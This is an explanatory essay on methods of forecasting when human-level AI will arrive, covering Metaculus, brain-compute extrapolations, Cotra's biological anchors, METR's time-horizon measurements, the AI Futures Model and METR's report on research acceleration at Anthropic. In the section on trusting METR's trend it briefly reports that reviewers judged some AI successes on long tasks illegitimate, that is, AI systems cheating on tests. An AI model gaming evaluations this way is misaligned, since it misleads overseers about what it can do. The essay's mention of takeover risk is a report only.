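The AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because panel members gave the probability that a majority will agree. But its answer depends on the opinion of a panel that may have different members in 2050, or may not exist at all. The panel's standards may also change. If people keep finding new faults in each generation of AI, the panel could go on denying that AGI exists long after a system meets the written definition. One question in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament depended on a single person's opinion, because it asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

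### Metaculus and its tests

Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time, relies on written tests instead. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set the easier target in January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) set a harder one in August.

By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had made forecasts on Metaculus's harder question about general AI. Their median date was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median for weakly general AI was September 2027.

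| Approximate time of forecast | Median for general AI | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | |
| 2022 | mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | April 2030 | December 2026 |
| Early 2026 | April 2033 | June 2028 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

Most of the change in Metaculus's forecast for general AI happened early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the predicted date had moved about 25 years closer in a single year. Since then it has stayed between 2030 and 2033, so the expected wait has shrunk mainly because time has passed.

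The dates have also moved later at times. Metaculus's forecast for general AI moved three years later between early 2025 and late February 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page. By mid-March, according to a newer copy on Longterm Wiki, it had moved seven months earlier, so a headline about Metaculus can be out of date within weeks. Similarly, among the individual forecasters that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, follows, most who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

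The forecasts don't fit together perfectly either. The median wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. That order is odd, although medians from separate questions don't add exactly and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question.

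*When will the first general AI system be devised* requires an AI to pass as human for two hours in a conversation that uses text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The AI must also control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. One successful demonstration is enough. According to The Decoder, the AI must also show expertise in many subjects and pass difficult reasoning tests. For weakly general AI, the tests include the maths section of an American college entrance exam and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*.

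A person who could do all of these things could probably learn most jobs, but a machine that could do them might not, because a company can train an AI for the particular tests. The rules require a single system to have all the skills, so a company can't combine a separate program for each test. But it can still train that system for months to build model cars, and the system may be very bad at building anything else.

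This makes the date earlier. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that true AGI will exist by the end of 2030 and would pass the tests, and another 20% chance that by then some narrower system will have passed them without being able to do most people's work. Her forecast for the Metaculus question should be 50% by 2030, although her own median date for AGI is later. The tests would delay the answer only if AGI arrived and nobody ran them, or if it could do everything except control a robot.

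Narrow tests probably explain part of the difference between Metaculus and LEAP. The Metaculus median isn't conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the fair comparison is between 2030 and 2057, a gap of 27 years. The robot requirement should push the Metaculus date later, since LEAP's definition excludes physical work. But LEAP's definition requires AI to do every desk job in the economy at a professional standard and an affordable price, which a few demonstrations can't establish. The forecasters also differ, since LEAP invites its experts while people choose to join Metaculus, and those who do may already expect AGI soon.

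## Dates from computing power and the human brain

Futurists in the 1980s and 1990s popularized a way of predicting when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation a human brain performs and extending the trend in computing power to the year when computers will match it. Anyone can redo this calculation, whereas usually nobody can check how survey respondents and panel members arrived at their dates.

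Years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a computer that is a million times too slow is six orders of magnitude short. If computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year (slightly more than tripling), the wait is 6 ÷ 0.5, or 12 years. If it grows by a fifth of an order of magnitude a year (doubling about every 18 months), the wait is 30 years.

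The brain estimate could be badly wrong, so it is worth seeing what a millionfold error does to the answer.

| Error in the brain estimate | True shortfall | Wait at half an order a year | Wait at a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million times too high | None | 0 years | 0 years |
| None | A million times | 12 years | 30 years |
| A million times too low | A trillion times | 24 years | 60 years |

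Because computing power grows exponentially, a millionfold error in the brain estimate moves the predicted date by 12 years if growth is half an order of magnitude a year, or by 30 years if it is a fifth. The growth rate needs more care. If computing power must still grow a millionfold, assuming the faster rate when the slower one is correct makes the date 18 years too early, even if the brain estimate is perfect.

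### Four forecasts from hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions a second.

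Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's computing power on chess was about a thirtieth of that estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency.

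Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations a second within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore based his prediction on when a computer that powerful would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how he had twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 1970s he put it at 10^12 operations a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10^13. He then compared volumes instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

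In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) relied largely on the steady trend in hardware and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not estimate the brain's computing power himself, but he described a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how far computers fell short of it. Some thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while others thought the gap might be as large as ten. If hardware improved by a fifth of an order of magnitude a year, those gaps would close in 2007 and 2042. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, progress in hardware might level off before closing it, and greater-than-human intelligence might never arrive.

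Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. For an upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, to get roughly 10^17 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12, which was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the lower estimate and 4.8 below the upper one. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The formula gives dates within about two years of his. For the software, he guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by about 2012.

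In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations a second, a cautious figure based on brain regions that researchers had already modelled. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. He allowed most of another decade for researchers to work out the brain's methods and copy them into software, and so predicted human-level AI by 2029.

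| Forecaster | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | None of his own | None given | 2005 to 2030, superhuman |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s, for $1,000 | Much the same, if software keeps pace |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004 to 2024, in a supercomputer | By about 2033, superhuman |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | About 2020, for $1,000 | 2029 |

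The hardware predictions were more accurate than the expectation that intelligence would soon follow. By October 2005, the supercomputer Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, well past Moravec's figure and within Bostrom's window. In a postscript that month, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only been setting out the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he gave less than a 50% chance.

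Moravec had argued about this with his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who believed that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. McCarthy joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec left a longer gap in *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected robots whose computers ran 10^14 instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

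Some forecasters add extra years for the difficulty of writing the software. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) remarked that every such allowance he had seen seemed to be based on intuition. He noted that, by one version of Moravec's estimate, anyone could already rent the computing power of a brain for about $3 an hour. Muehlhauser gave very little weight to forecasts based on computing power. He also warned against treating their rough agreement with expert surveys as support, because many of the experts had probably read Moravec and Kurzweil.

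### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace the intuitive allowance with a calculation in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Modern AI systems learn their abilities in training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system for a second. She therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone could afford it.

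Cotra started from an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who had judged that about 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. She then used several biological facts as "anchors", each of which suggests a different amount of training.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine learns about as efficiently as a child. At 10^15 operations a second, a person's brain performs 10^24 operations in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries since neurons appeared. That is about 10^25 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 in total.

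Three neural network anchors fall between these extremes and rely on what was known in 2020 about training AI. Cotra assumed a network that runs on 10^16 operations a second, ten times the figure for the brain, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient than the brain. The network would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It would need roughly 6 × 10^14 training examples if data needs kept growing with network size as they had before.

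How much computation each example takes depends on how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Guessing the next word gives feedback within a second, but feedback on running a company may take years. If feedback takes one second, training needs 10^16 × 6 × 10^14, or about 6 × 10^30 operations. If it takes 1,000 seconds, training needs a thousand times as many.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
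|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24, before any allowance for less efficient learning | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 15 minutes | about 10^31 to 10^34 | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 12 days | about 10^34 to 10^37 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 30 years | about 10^37 to 10^40 | 15% |
| Genome (a network with one parameter per byte of human DNA) | about 10^33 | 10% |
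| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

To turn the number of operations required into dates, Cotra projected three trends. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and she expected that number to double every two and a half years. She projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the richest country's gross domestic product. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

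In a simplified version of the calculation for 2050, computing power per dollar has doubled twelve times since 2020, to about 4 × 10^20 operations. The spending ceiling by then is about $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10^32 operations. Better algorithms have also halved the required computation twelve times, so each operation is worth about 4,000 operations in 2020, and the total is equivalent to nearly 10^36. That covers the lifetime, genome and 15-minute anchors and about two-thirds of the 12-day range, which together carry a little over half of the weight. Cotra's full calculation, which also limited the total gain from algorithms, gave a median of 2052.

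In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she now required less of AI for it to count as transformative. She thought AI that could take over AI research might be enough to transform the world. Research on software gives fairly quick feedback, so she put more weight on the anchors that require less computing power.

### Does biology set the requirement?

The main objection is that the amount of computation a brain or evolution used is a poor guide to how much an engineered system needs. By Moravec's own figures, a brain equivalent to 10^14 instructions a second does general calculation at less than one instruction a second. Inferring a pocket calculator's requirements from the brain would therefore overestimate them by a factor of at least 100 trillion. For all anyone knows, the brain is similarly inefficient at planning or science. Evolution was not directed at producing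 intelligence, and nearly all the computation in the 10^41 figure went on small animals finding food and avoiding predators.

The objection also applies to the weights. Cotra's anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and no biological fact determines that the 12-day network should get 30% and evolution 10%. These weights are judgements, much like the allowances for software that Muehlhauser complained about, though Cotra published hers so that others could change them.

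Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied in 2021 that the anchors are more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. If blind evolution produced human intelligence with 10^41 operations, engineers who can choose their goals and copy what works shouldn't need many more. So if 10^41 operations become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI won't arrive by then. Cotra's report also allows for better algorithms, so it doesn't treat the biological figures as fixed.

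This is a good reply to people who are sure that human-level AI is centuries away. It gives much less support to the 2052 median, because the true requirement could lie anywhere below an upper bound. The bound itself is also somewhat uncertain, because engineers may have to simulate the planet-wide environment in which evolution took place, and evolution may have produced human intelligence partly by luck.

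### What the newest models used

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations each, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that outsiders had generally guessed too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

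Cotra's assumptions imply that the largest training run of 2026 would use about 7 × 10^26 operations, so these models used less computation than she projected for the frontier. They used at most a hundred times the raw lifetime anchor, and less than a ten-thousandth of what the lowest neural network anchor requires with 2020 methods. McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though IT之家 reports that he still considers computing power an important foundation for AI research.

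There were early signs of this. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective computation available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 25, and more computing power contributed a factor of 300,000. The combined growth was more than one order of magnitude a year, over five times the rate in the futurists' slower scenarios.

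Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a newer estimate of the contribution from algorithms. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models, and related it to F, the number of operations in training:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation raises the score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues found k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since models in one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

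The estimates are very uncertain. If k is smaller, extra computation explains less of the improvement and algorithms must explain more. The newest LLaMA generation has a lower k than the older two and implies a twentyfold fall each year, while they imply a four- or fivefold fall. Ho and colleagues give an overall range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

The table uses their range in place of Cotra's assumption about algorithms in the simplified sum. It keeps her other assumptions, sets no limit on the total gain, and shows when the total would reach the level that her assumptions give for 2050.

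| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Year |
|---|---|
| None | about 2077 |
| By a quarter (Cotra's halving every two and a half years) | 2050 |
| Sixfold | 2030 |
| Fiftyfold | 2025 |

The central estimate brings the date forward by 20 years. But the table gives more reason to distrust the method than to believe in 2030, since one poorly measured input can move the answer by half a century. A fiftyfold fall every year since 2020 is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA generation that produces the highest figures. A rate measured on recent models also may not have held in 2020, and may not hold in 2030.

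The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small runs but help a lot in large ones. If so, no single yearly factor can make the conversion from 2026 operations to 2020 operations that a comparison with Cotra's anchors requires. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same problem but did not have enough data to test for it.

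Forecasters can account for the new evidence in Cotra's framework by entering a faster rate of algorithmic progress, but they can't do so in the older hardware argument, which has no term for algorithms. If much of the progress now comes from algorithms, though, forecasters need to know how quickly algorithms are improving, and Ho and colleagues could estimate that only by first measuring what the models can do.

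## Dates from the measured progress of AI systems

Forecasters can also extrapolate from what AI systems have learned to do, rather than from computing power. This method has given dates in 2027 and dates centuries away, depending on how forecasters measure progress. The late dates originated with Hanson, who asked experts what share of the distance to human level their fields had covered. The early dates rely heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

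### Hanson's poll

Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, attended a conference on probability in AI in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in about 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, and he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question until 2017.

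According to AI Impacts, about half of the answers fell between 5% and 10%, but some were far outside that range. Its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists 20% for language processing and less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. In constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, as in timetabling), one expert said that machines had passed human level 20 years earlier.

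Years for the whole distance = 20 ÷ share covered in 20 years

An answer of 10% gives 200 years and an answer of 5% gives 400, both including the 20 already passed. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries.

The calculation assumes that a field gains the same number of percentage points every 20 years. Suppose instead that a field's abilities double every four years and have just reached 10% of human level. A straight line through the last 20 years puts human level about 180 years away. If the abilities keep doubling at the same rate, the field needs 3.3 more doublings, which take 13 years. The experts had no unit for measuring the distance to human level, so nobody can tell which calculation fits their answers.

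The total distance may also change as people learn more about the problem. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that researchers see the full scope of human-level AI only as they solve parts of it, so the goal moves further away as they make progress. Hanson partly guarded against this by asking about each field as people had understood it 20 years earlier.

Hanson's result depended a lot on whom he asked. The 2016 AI Impacts survey included a similar question, and AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) ran the same extrapolation on both sets of answers. The answers from Hanson's 15 or so experts implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020, while the survey's 107 usable answers implied 36 years. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the survey, answers from the eight people with that much experience implied 142 years, and answers from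 those with less than ten years implied 24.

Veterans and newcomers could both have described past progress accurately if it had recently sped up, as 67% of the survey's respondents believed, because the veterans' averages included the slower decades. Henry Kautz told Hanson in 2016 that language processing had covered 10% of the distance, with noticeable acceleration in the last five years. ChatGPT came out six years after he gave that estimate, whereas a linear extrapolation from it would have left 180 years to go.

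### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in units of human working time. It has skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Where nobody succeeded, it estimates a time. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

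Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on LessWrong. Those figures imply that b is about 0.8. For a task that takes a person eight hours, t/h is 3.5 and the curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success. A system with a two-hour horizon can therefore fail at tasks that take a person less than two hours and succeed at some that take longer.

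METR next plots the horizons against the systems' release dates and calculates how long they take to double. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about six and a half months. Recent growth is faster, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days for systems released since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. It also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the gap between them isn't closing.

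METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that AI systems can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

The extrapolation multiplies the number of doublings between two task lengths by the doubling time. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour.

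| From one hour to | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 3 | 12 months | 21 months |
| A working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 21 months | 37 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 11 | 44 months | 77 months |

The time horizon of the best systems passed one hour in the spring of 2025 and reached about a week by November 2026, roughly 20 months later, which fits the faster rate of one doubling every four months. Two more doublings would bring it to a month, in the summer of 2027 at that rate or in early 2028 at seven months per doubling. An 80% chance of success on month-long tasks would take about ten months longer at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one, if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed as it was for GPT-5.

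### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times, however, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so this error would shift forecast dates by only about five months at the faster rate. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be tested with the public data.

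The newest systems are also close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

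Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range METR's assumption held up fairly well, which is reassuring for extrapolations that start from an hour or more. The analysis can't show that the pattern continues for tasks much longer than those in the set.

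Most of METR's tasks have checkable answers, and AI does worse on work that requires judgement. According to Faisal, no system met the standard on judgement-heavy tasks in METR's November results. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six systems, including the two that led its capability index, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

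Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon is enough for human-level AI before they can predict a date from it. A month might be enough for some jobs, since people often split longer projects into parts, but other jobs might require a horizon as long as a career.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to predict a date from measurements like these. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI companies using AI to speed up their own research until they build superintelligence. The group's later forecasts come from a computer model, the AI Futures Model, which has three main milestones on the way to superintelligence.

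| Milestone | When a system reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

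The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The forecaster sets the amount of effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and the model calculates when a company will reach that amount.

The calculation includes a feedback loop. As AI gets better at writing code and at choosing experiments (a skill the group calls research taste), researchers find better algorithms sooner. These algorithms make effective compute grow faster, which produces better AI and speeds up the research again. In August 2026 the group added a delay to account for the training run a company needs before it can use its new algorithms. This change made the fastest accelerations less likely.

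At first the group used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, which involved a lot of guesswork. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at the faster rate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it isn't clear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

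The same update introduced a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and expected an Automated Coder when it reached 20. An uplift of 1 means no help, so he extrapolated the uplift minus 1 and assumed that this difference doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

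The result depends on the current uplift, and estimates of it differ widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and one of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

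### From *AI 2027* to later dates and back

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. Progress then looked slower than in the scenario for a while. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's thread pointed out that the *AI 2027* curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. When the group released its model around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, so he must have expected AGI even later.

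In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier again because horizons were growing faster than they had assumed and coding agents had become much more useful and popular. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
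| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model in August, but Lifland's date for a 90% chance of an Automated Coder was 2070 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR.

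### METR's report on Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

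The main public evidence is a capability index that combines many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

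METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help rival developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and infers that METR's private case is stronger than its public one. That may be so, but METR adds that much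 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. In a confidential version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

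### How the report became a forecast

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple way to get this number is to take 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 and add 1. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the overall speed-up of 1.4 that METR found across all developers.

Lifland and colleagues' model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions. They kept only the futures in which AI's contribution in November 2026 matched a speed-up of 1.7, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was then February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up in May 2026 to be only 1.2.

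They compared this with several simpler extrapolations:

- a straight line through recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI had automated gave late 2027
- the speed-ups that employees reported gave mid-2028

Agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on data from one company. The filtering is also a problem because it keeps the model and treats the observed speed-up as certain, though METR itself allowed for a much smaller one. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so either the model or the observation is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model and reached no firm conclusion.

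Other forecasters also revised their dates, though not all by as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were only now making changes that they should have made months earlier.

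### Would automated research lead to human-level AI?

The most important objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research. People who expect human-level AI much later often accept that this research will be automated, but think progress in other fields will then have to wait for something else, such as data that companies must collect from the outside world. Reed (2026) also argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence across all domains.

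Mowshowitz gives the standard reply that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher can set it to work on whatever its AI still does badly. This reply is strong where the obstacle is a lack of good algorithms, but weaker where progress depends on slow experiments or on work whose quality nobody can judge for years. A surgeon's training or a company's ten-year strategy, for example, can't be rerun a million times on a computer. METR's report provides no evidence on whether a Superhuman AI Researcher could fix these remaining weaknesses.

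### Is AI causing the speed-up?

Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

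The forecast depends on what is causing the speed-up. If it is AI, better AI will cause a larger speed-up, but if it is computing power for experiments, further acceleration depends on how much more of it Anthropic can buy.

Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are hard to believe. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli had earlier used a lower factor of 7 to account for METR's findings, and calculated that it implied Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a factor of 4 very unlikely, if it means that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

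METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Counting output is also unreliable. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

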